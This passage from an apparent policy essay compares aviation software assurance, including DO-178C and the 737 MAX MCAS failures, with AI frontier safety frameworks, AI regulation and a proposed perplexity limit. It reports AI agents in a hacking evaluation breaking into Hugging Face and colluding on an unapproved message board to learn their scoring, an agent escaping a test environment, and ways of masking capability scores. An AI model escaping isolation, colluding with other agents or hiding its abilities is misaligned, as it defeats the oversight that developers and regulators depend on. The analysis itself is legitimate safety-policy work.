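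At Level D, the argument's conclusion is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. The two main premises are that the software's high-level requirements reflect what the aircraft system needs, and that the code satisfies them. Both premises are about correctness, and a correct program is safe only if its requirements include everything that safety demands. DO-178C assumes that a separate safety assessment ensures this. The same assessment decides what level the software needs, so a mistake there can lead a company to check the wrong requirements, and to check them less thoroughly than it should.

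Holloway and Graydon also found that many of the reasons for DO-178C's requirements were missing. For example, a Level D developer must show that the high-level requirements comply with the system's requirements, can be traced to them, and are accurate and consistent. Neither the standard nor its supporting documents explain why this is enough at Level D but not at Level C. The committee behind the standard had tried to write a full rationale. Its members generally agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but they disagreed about why, and even more about which levels each objective belonged to.

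Holloway and Graydon thought the overall argument was reasonable, provided that the safety assessment is sound. They couldn't judge most of the supporting steps without the details of a particular product. So the project clarified what DO-178C relies on, but it couldn't show that the standard's objectives achieve their purpose.

### Missing data on the levels

Daniels found no public figures on how many defects remain in Level A software, or whether it has fewer than software at lower levels. The closest evidence was Andy German's study of software for the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport aircraft. German used static analysis, which looks for mistakes in code without running it, and found no significant difference between Levels A and B. These levels have almost the same objectives, so the result doesn't show that the whole scale is useless. Comparing Levels A and D would be more informative.

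Other researchers have made similar criticisms of assurance and integrity levels. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly argue in *Software Safety Arguments* that the evidence a company gathers for a level need not show quantitatively that the software has achieved that level. The US National Academies' *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) was more pessimistic. It found that developers of dependable systems review, document and test their work far more than other developers do, but use the same underlying methods, which "cannot dependably deliver today's complex applications".

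McDermid (2014), in *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, considers it infeasible to show a correlation between standards and accidents. Software also depends on engineers' skills, management and tools, and no company works exactly as a standard describes. McDermid had earlier questioned whether there is evidence that risk varies with assurance level. The 2014 paper proposes the easier test of whether higher levels leave less doubt about the software.

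McDermid distinguishes doubts about whether the requirements are right from doubts about whether the code meets them. Experts could list the doubts that remain at each level of a standard. If the list doesn't get shorter at higher levels, those levels don't provide the extra confidence they are meant to. McDermid suspects that some standards would fail this test, including one for railway software.

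Daniels proposes an experiment on existing open-source software, such as the encryption library OpenSSL. One team would check the software to Level D, while a second would check it to Level C, then do the additional work for Level B and finally Level A. Researchers would compare the number of defects found with the effort spent at each stage. The experiment wouldn't measure how many crashes a level prevents, but if the work for Level A found almost nothing new, that work would be hard to justify.

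### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. The aircraft had a new software function, MCAS, that automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. On both flights, false readings from one sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly, and the pilots lost control.

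MCAS worked as Boeing had specified, but there were mistakes in the safety assessment. According to a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing had classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as a major failure condition, two classes below catastrophic, and assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem. Boeing checked this in a simulator by moving the tail surface as MCAS would, but didn't simulate a faulty sensor. In the accidents, the bad sensor readings also set off other alarms, and the crews didn't respond as Boeing had assumed. Indonesia's investigators found that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidelines but wrong.

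Classifying MCAS as major mattered because aviation's strictest requirements apply only to catastrophic conditions. One is that no single failure may cause the condition, so a function classed as major could depend on a single sensor. A major condition also requires only Level C software. But raising the software to Level A wouldn't have fixed MCAS, because developers would have checked the code more thoroughly against the same requirements. Boeing changed those requirements to return the aircraft to service, and MCAS now compares two sensors and activates only once each time they show too steep an angle.

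Rushby had warned of this kind of problem in 2011, after finding that essentially all failures of flight software came from bad requirements and none from programming errors. That finding is encouraging evidence about the part of the work that DO-178 covers, but it also means that the clean record depends on what people count as a software failure. The MAX crashes count by Rushby's standard of perfection, which compares software with what the requirements should have been, but not by a definition that compares it only with the requirements as written.

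### Grading the AI frameworks

AI frameworks are too new to have a comparable record, so researchers have mostly assessed what developers promise in them. The most detailed assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria, from 0% for no mention of a practice to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring, two others reviewed it, and the team published its reasons for all 780 scores.

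The last column below combines the best score that any developer achieved on each criterion.

| Area | Median | Highest-scoring developer | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

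A developer could score three times the median by copying commitments that its competitors have already made. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can borrow practices such as risk committees and internal audits from older industries. Stelling and colleagues suggest that better risk analysis may need methods that don't exist yet.

None of the twelve developers scored above 22% on defining its risk tolerance, meaning the most risk it will accept. Meta got the top score for describing the catastrophes it wants to prevent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't give an acceptable probability. None of the developers combines severity with probability in its risk tolerance, or sets measurable standards for safeguards against misuse, such as how often attackers may get past them.

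These scores partly reflect the choice of criteria. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which also helped write the framework of G42, one of the companies graded. They took their criteria from the proposal by Campos and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote the grading. That proposal asks developers to set risk thresholds, which most developers have deliberately avoided. A low score on risk tolerance therefore shows that a company hasn't adopted the numerical approach, which might not bother someone who considers such numbers unverifiable. But a company that doesn't explain what it means by "severe" or "acceptable" has a weaker framework, whether or not one favours numerical thresholds.

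### Revisions that weakened commitments

Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were working. In its February 2025 draft, xAI promised that outside experts would test its safeguards. In the August version, it said only that it may give such experts unredacted versions of its publications. xAI also changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases to a statement that it may do so.

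The final version also dropped specific capability thresholds that were in the draft. Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. The company released it without a model card, the usual summary of test results, despite a commitment to share them.

Google DeepMind made its framework less specific between versions 2.0 and 3.0. Version 2.0 included a threshold for AI that substantially accelerates AI research, for example to twice the pace of 2020–2024. Version 3.0 compared progress with "historical rates" and gave no figure. It also allowed the company to consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models, and replaced the names of three oversight councils with a general reference to governance.

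Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company can weaken its public promises while improving its internal practice, or because it has learned that an earlier promise was a mistake. Neither company gave a clear justification, so outsiders couldn't tell whether either of these had happened. In 2026, after the grading period, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone and explained its reasons at length.

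Graydon and Holloway distinguish between assessing a standard as written and assessing it as companies apply it. The grading covers only the frameworks as written. A company gets credit for having a capability threshold, even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model in time, and gets no credit for good practices it doesn't publish. The scores therefore show how much outsiders can hold a developer to, but they don't measure how safe its models are.

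### Hazards that a framework doesn't anticipate

Before assigning software levels, aircraft engineers list the aircraft's functions, such as controlling the elevators or managing fuel. They then ask what would happen if each function stopped, worked incorrectly or acted when it shouldn't. Engineers can still misjudge the consequences, as Boeing did, but the list helps them notice what they have left out.

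AI developers usually start with a list of catastrophes. Most of the twelve frameworks cover two to four areas, such as weapons, hacking and loss of control. Stelling and colleagues gave nine of the developers a score of zero on commitments to look for unknown kinds of risk before release, and gave the other three at most 10%. Meta scored better on looking for new risks after release. An early version of OpenAI's framework had a team for identifying new categories of risk, but the version they graded didn't.

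In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and found that the agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had communicated on an unapproved message board. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI would score the evaluation.

Hacking was already one of the risks in OpenAI's framework. But such frameworks mainly use tests to decide what protection a model needs, and here the test itself caused the harm. A developer with a list of dangerous abilities won't necessarily ask what could go wrong while measuring them. As with MCAS, people had relied on an assumption about the surrounding system, in this case that the agents were isolated. We can't tell from one incident whether frameworks reduce harm overall, because nobody knows how many other incidents they have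 prevented.

### A systematic search for hazards

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that developers' frameworks mention workshops and discussions with experts but don't describe any systematic way to identify hazards. Mylius suggests using Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that engineers already use in aviation, the car industry and defence. It has four steps:

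1. Decide which losses to prevent, and what states of the system could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what information comes back. The controllers can be people, teams or software.
3. For each action a controller can take, ask whether it could be dangerous to leave it out, do it incorrectly, do it at the wrong time, or do it for too long or too short a time.
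4. Work out what could cause each of these dangerous actions, and turn the causes into safety requirements.

Unlike methods that start with broken components, STPA can find accidents in which every part works as its designers intended, so it suits problems like MCAS. For the July evaluation, analysts could have treated keeping the agents apart as one of the actions in the third step, and would then have had to ask how the isolation might fail and how anyone would find out. This is easy to suggest in hindsight, though, and a team that trusted the isolation might have answered those questions badly.

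Mylius tried the method on a published plan for keeping an untrusted AI agent under control while it does research inside an AI company, and found technical, human and organisational faults. For example, security staff might detect a problem but lack the authority to shut the system down when research managers want to continue. A test of the model's abilities wouldn't reveal that the staff lacked this authority.

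Mylius's demonstration used a hypothetical system, so it doesn't show that STPA would prevent accidents at an AI company. Mylius also accepts that other systematic methods might find the same problems. Some practical evidence comes from Google, where two engineers worked part-time for five months on an STPA of a service's reliability. They found defects, and fixing these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a promising result for a modest effort, but it concerns past service failures, not catastrophes from AI.

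### How to test whether frameworks reduce harm

The most direct test would be to compare how often incidents happen with and without a framework. But there are few frontier developers, they differ in many other ways, and catastrophes are too rare to count. Even lesser incidents can be too few to show whether a framework works. Suppose a company has ten serious incidents in one year, adopts a new rule, and has five the next year. Even if the rule had no effect, there would be about a 15% chance of the fifteen incidents splitting at least this favourably. A good framework may also increase the number of recorded incidents at first, because staff start to report ones they used to ignore.

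The parts of a framework are easier to test separately than the whole framework is. A developer could randomly assign testers to a model with or without a safeguard and compare how often each group obtains dangerous help. This would show whether the safeguard works against those testers, but not how much real harm it prevents.

Researchers could also test conditions that any useful framework must meet. For example, two groups of evaluators could use the same test results to decide separately whether a model had crossed a threshold. If they often disagreed, the threshold couldn't reliably trigger anything. Reviewers could also apply McDermid's test by listing what might still go wrong at each threshold after the developer had met all its requirements, then checking whether stricter requirements left less doubt.

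Another question is whether frameworks change what companies do. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 more protection than its thresholds required, but a cautious company might do this without a framework, just as the best aviation teams might build safe software without DO-178. To separate a framework's effect from a company's own caution, developers could record their planned safeguards before they see the evaluation results, and later publish which decisions the framework changed.

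Researchers could compare methods for finding hazards by testing them on past incidents. One team could apply STPA to a system as it was before an incident while another ran the usual expert workshop, with neither knowing what had happened. If the STPA team predicted more of the actual causes across many incidents, without listing far more possibilities, developers would have a good reason to adopt STPA.

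Most of these tests need data that companies prefer to keep private. Graydon and Holloway suggest that a trusted intermediary could collect the data, remove identifying details and give it to researchers. AI developers could also introduce new requirements in a way that makes their effects easier to measure. For example, a company that plans to require a hazard analysis for every internal agent could start with a randomly chosen half of its projects and compare the number of incidents in each half before extending the rule.

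## Who sets the acceptable level, and who checks it?

Experiments can show how well a safeguard works, but somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable and whether a product stays within that limit. In aviation, the FAA publishes the severity classes and the limit for each. A manufacturer proposes a class for each failure condition and a way to show compliance, and the FAA decides whether to accept them. If it refuses certification, airlines can't put the aircraft into service.

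The FAA authorises some of the manufacturers' own employees to approve work on its behalf, as it did for much of the work on the 737 MAX. This makes aviation's checks less independent than they may look, but the FAA chooses which tasks to delegate and can take them back.

Frontier developers have mostly set the acceptable level themselves and checked their own models against it. As the Frontier Model Forum explains in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), they specify in advance which abilities concern them, then use the results of their assessments to help decide how to proceed with development and release.

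### A number for the harm but not for its probability

Governments have begun to write rules for these decisions, and companies have proposed some too. The EU has the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), whose safety chapter covers the most advanced models. California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, in September 2025. Anthropic has drafted a federal bill, which Tech Times UK describes in *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), based on reporting by Politico. OpenAI proposed shared limits for the industry in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026). The table compares these rules and proposals with the FAA's rules for aircraft systems.

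| Rule or proposal | Severity | Probability | Capability | Who judges compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA rules | Five classes | A limit for every class except the mildest | Not used | The FAA, before the aircraft enters service |
| EU code | No figure | The company makes an estimate, but there is no limit | Tiers that the company defines | The company, with the European Commission able to intervene |
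| SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | "Foreseeable and material" | Thresholds that the company defines | The company, with the state able to penalise broken promises |
| Anthropic's draft | The same figures | "Foreseeable, imminent" | None reported | Registered evaluators, then a judge |
| OpenAI's proposal | No figure | None | Perplexity and other measures, at a level still to be chosen | Nobody named |

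SB 53 and Anthropic's draft both give a number for the harm but only adjectives for its probability. Suppose one model has a 1 in 20 chance per year of contributing to an attack that kills 60 people, and another has a 1 in 20,000 chance of contributing to one that kills 60 million. The first would cause three deaths a year on average and the second 3,000. Both attacks exceed the 50-person threshold for a catastrophe, so the threshold doesn't help anyone decide which model to stop. That decision depends on whether a 1 in 20,000 chance counts as "material" or "imminent", and people could reasonably disagree.

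The figure in Anthropic's draft defines the size of harm that the government could act to prevent. It doesn't make 49 deaths acceptable. According to Tech Times UK, critics complained that the draft lets companies dictate acceptable body counts, but that complaint misreads the figure.

Leaving out the probability makes sense because neither a judge nor a software engineer could verify a very low one. The committee behind DO-178B left it out for that reason and instead gave every manufacturer the same list of objectives to meet. SB 53 and the EU code, however, let each company write much of its own list.

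### Europe's risk tiers

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms from these models. The code of practice is a voluntary way to comply, according to the chairs who led its drafting. A company that doesn't sign it, as Meta chose not to in 2025, must meet the same legal obligations some other way.

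For each systemic risk, a company that signs the code must:

1. Define measurable tiers based on a model's abilities, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. The company may add other measures, such as risk estimates.
2. Estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, in numbers or words.
3. Compare the model with the tiers, leaving a margin for mistakes such as abilities that the tests failed to bring out.
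4. Go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable.

The code requires tiers for the four risks it singles out: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For some other risks, it allows different criteria instead.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable, but must do so in advance. This keeps them from quietly accepting more risk as a release date approaches. A company can still revise its framework, but it must record what changed and why, and send the new version to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models.

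Two companies can also choose very different tiers and both comply. In the blackout example, a model that solved 60% of the hacking tasks gave criminals a 1% chance of breaking in, and one that solved 80% gave them a 10% chance. If one company put its limit at 60% and another at 80%, the second would be accepting ten times the risk. The AI Office could question the second company's reasons, but the code sets no common figure that both companies must meet.

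Outside evaluators normally have to test the model as well. A company can skip outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The company sends the AI Office a report on the model, usually before release.

The AI Office doesn't issue anything like an aircraft certificate, and a company can release a model without the Commission's approval. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. Since August 2026, it has also been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, officials might not use these powers until the public already has access to a model.

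### California's reliance on published promises

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets and applies thresholds for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but the law doesn't specify the thresholds. When companies release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and say how far they involved outside evaluators. They must report serious safety incidents to the state.

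In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend this approach as a way to deal with uncertainty. Acting too early could lock in bad rules, while waiting could expose people to serious harm. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own risk management, because they have much of the expertise, and gives public bodies information to check the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

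If a developer breaks its own framework, the law lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation. These duties apply only to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million, so one violation would cost a company less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

Enforcing a company's own commitments also gives it a reason to make weaker ones. A developer that says only that it "may" let outsiders test its safeguards breaks no commitment if it doesn't. xAI made a change of this kind in August 2025, before SB 53 passed, so the law may not have been the reason. But the law does nothing to make vague commitments less attractive. It does require companies to publish and justify significant changes to their frameworks, which at least makes the weakening visible. Singer and colleagues list how detailed frameworks should be among the decisions California faces as it implements the law. A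 state-written list of minimum commitments would make it harder for a company to comply by promising very little.

SB 53 does set a numerical threshold for which models it covers. It applies to those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that frontier AI laws are mostly based on the assumption that models improve through ever larger pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies were already turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. SB 53 partly deals with this by counting the computing power used in later stages of training, but it doesn't count the computing power a model uses while answering.

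The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions of the models and companies covered. This gives the state a regular way to correct an outdated number. The required yearly review doesn't include the definition of catastrophic risk.

### Anthropic's draft bill

According to Tech Times UK, Anthropic's draft adds outside evaluators, registered with the US Commerce Department, who would periodically assess developers and their advanced models. If they found an imminent risk of a catastrophe from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model's release or use.

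The 72 hours start only when the assessment ends. If an evaluator found something alarming in the first week of a two-month assessment, the deadline would still be almost two months away. A requirement to report dangerous findings as soon as they appear would fix this without changing the rest of the process.

The word "imminent" could cause a bigger problem. Suppose a developer wants to publish a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, and the model could help a group build a biological weapon over two years. A judge who read the word narrowly would have to allow the release, because the attack wouldn't be imminent that day. By the time it was, it would be too late to withdraw the model, because nobody can recall published weights.

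The draft also puts the burden of proof on the government. An aircraft manufacturer must satisfy the FAA before its aircraft can enter service, whereas an AI developer could release a model unless the government persuaded a judge to stop it. If nobody could tell how dangerous a model was, the developer could release it.

Supporters could answer that a government free to block any model might do so for political reasons, and that a judge would help prevent this. But a law could include a judge and still put the burden of proof on the developer. The regulator would refuse approval when the developer's evidence fell short, and the developer could challenge the refusal in court.

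Developers could pay their evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to report a favorable result, but an evaluator who wants to be hired again still has a reason to avoid upsetting clients. Developers would have less influence if the Commerce Department assigned the evaluators and collected the fees.

The draft would also override some state requirements on disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation. According to Tech Times UK, it would not override every state AI law, and the exact scope of the override depends on the draft's wording.

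### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to agree on how far the abilities of superintelligent AI may exceed those of people. In an essay of 30 November 2026, they proposed limits that could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before going past each limit. They suggested perplexity as a shared measure, a week after Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for industry-wide limits based on it.

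Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives a probability, p, to the token that actually comes next. Its score is:

log-perplexity = average of −ln p over all the tokens

A lower score means better predictions. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Manheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit and on what they must achieve before crossing it, such as a new way to monitor models' reasoning.

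Manheim points out that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, with values of −ln p that add up to 1,040 for each. If the first company's method produces 1,300 tokens, its model averages 0.80 per token. If the second's produces 1,600, its model averages 0.65. With a limit of 0.70, only the second company would have to stop. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so this would count against Anthropic. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the distortion if everyone used the same text.

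Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the essay doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored the limit.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's own scores and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but described three drawbacks of this one.

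First, perplexity measures a model only after pretraining, so it misses what the model gains from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for good answers and successful work. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan compared OpenAI models using a combined score for ability. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining result, but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3 but a lower ability score, 137 against 149. A limit on perplexity would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that o3's pretraining result was roughly the same as GPT-4o's, although o3 scored 22 points higher on ability.

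OpenAI's figures show the same weakness over a longer period. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity, although they came out almost three years apart. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Among open-weight reasoning models, ability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did among the best of these models overall (95% confidence interval, 35% to 75%). If that also held for the leading companies, a limit would at best roughly halve the speed of progress. The real effect could be smaller, because companies would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning once pretraining was restricted.

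Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could very easily make its score look worse without making the model weaker. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that don't behave as people intend. Anthropic trains models on thousands of simulated tasks, called reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

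Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to the dangers people worry about, but harder to measure. For example, Anthropic and Mowshowitz disagreed over whether AI had doubled the pace of progress inside the company.

### What remains to verify

A perplexity limit avoids the testing times that defeated software engineers. Suppose the values of −ln p vary from token to token with a standard deviation of 1.5. With a million independent tokens, the standard error of the average is:

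1.5 ÷ √1,000,000 = 0.0015

That is precise enough to tell 0.68 from 0.70. Real tokens aren't independent, so a tester would need more text, but the test is still practical, unlike waiting for three billion hours without a failure.

Checking that the score reflects the model's real capability is harder. An aircraft manufacturer wants its product to do well in tests, but an AI developer close to a capability limit benefits when its model does badly. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover give an extreme example of a misleading score. A model that never produced the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to some correct tokens.

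Less extreme changes would also work. Suppose a punctuation mark makes up 2% of the test text, and a model that scores 0.65 usually gives it a probability of one half where it belongs. If the developer trains the model to give the mark one chance in a million instead, the score rises by:

0.02 × (13.8 − 0.7) ≈ 0.26

The model now scores 0.91, far from a limit of 0.70, and might reason as well as before. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would probably notice blatant tricks like these. To find subtler ones, the auditors would have to examine the company's training methods and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. Even then, they might not be able to tell whether the company had cheated or had adopted a new training method that happened to raise its score.

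Other capability tests have a similar weakness, since a low score doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* adds that developers justify releasing models partly by arguing that the risk can't exceed a certain level, and that tests models have mastered no longer support such arguments. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, had warned in 2025 that evaluations were not on track to fill the role that this kind of regulation gives them.

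Even an honest score wouldn't show how dangerous a model is, since Pachocki can't say which abilities will appear at a given perplexity. The limit can still work as a stopping point, because nobody needs to estimate a probability to hold models at a score of 0.70. But it postpones the verification problem until a developer asks to go further. The developer must then show that its safeguards are good enough, and someone has to judge how likely they are to fail.

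Postponing it could still be worthwhile if researchers used the time to develop better safeguards and ways to test them. Larsen and colleagues support the proposal for this reason, if a reasonable third party is the judge. But they warn that companies could keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force. If a company then broke the limit, or someone stole its methods, models' abilities could quickly reach the level they would have reached without it. They would therefore also restrict research into more efficient pretraining, though this restriction would be much harder to check than a model's score.

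### Should developers set their own limits?

Developers know their models better than anyone else and can often learn a new model's capabilities before outsiders have access to it. This is a good reason to involve them in designing tests, but a weaker reason to let them choose the acceptable risk, which depends on what people are willing to accept. Altman and Brockman concede this when they write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

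In aviation, committees that include industry engineers wrote DO-178, and regulators decide whether to accept it as a way to comply with their rules. A similar committee could write evaluation methods for AI while a public authority chose the limit. The authority would still need enough experts to recognise a bad method, and people with this expertise are in demand. By the time *Trust but Verify* appeared, one member of its writing group had moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI. Another contributor had gone to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53.

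Developers can also change their rules faster than governments can. Anthropic revised its policy several times in 2026, while the FAA took until 2024 to add a severity class that European regulators had used since the 1980s. A fixed legal threshold for a particular test could be obsolete within a year. But a law can specify which harm to prevent and which authority decides, and leave the tests to guidance that the authority updates. The FAA, for example, puts its one-in-a-billion figure in a guidance circular rather than in the binding rule.

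The conflict of interest is harder to fix from inside a company. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a restricted test environment, and that this came "at a real competitive cost". The pause shows that a developer can restrain itself, but the competitive disadvantage gives every developer a reason to decide that the next incident doesn't require a pause. OpenAI argues for shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. Those rules would have to apply to companies that don't volunteer, which an agreement among developers can't guarantee.

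People who would suffer from a catastrophe have no say in a company's framework, and most of them will never be its customers. But governments also have competing interests, such as staying ahead of rival countries, and a regulator that depends on developers for information may come to see risks as the developers do. If a government set the limit, voters and courts could at least hold somebody responsible for it.

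Whoever sets the limit, the checker needs to be able to get evidence as well as access. Several companies have promised outside evaluators access to their operations, but access alone isn't evidence (Brookings, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, 2026). An evaluator who can only ask a model questions might never discover that training had hidden one of its abilities. The FAA can ask a manufacturer for more analysis or another test, and withhold the certificate until it gets a satisfactory answer. An AI evaluator who finds a gap in the evidence usually has to rely on the developer to fill it, and under Anthropic's draft, a gap alone wouldn't be enough to stop a release.
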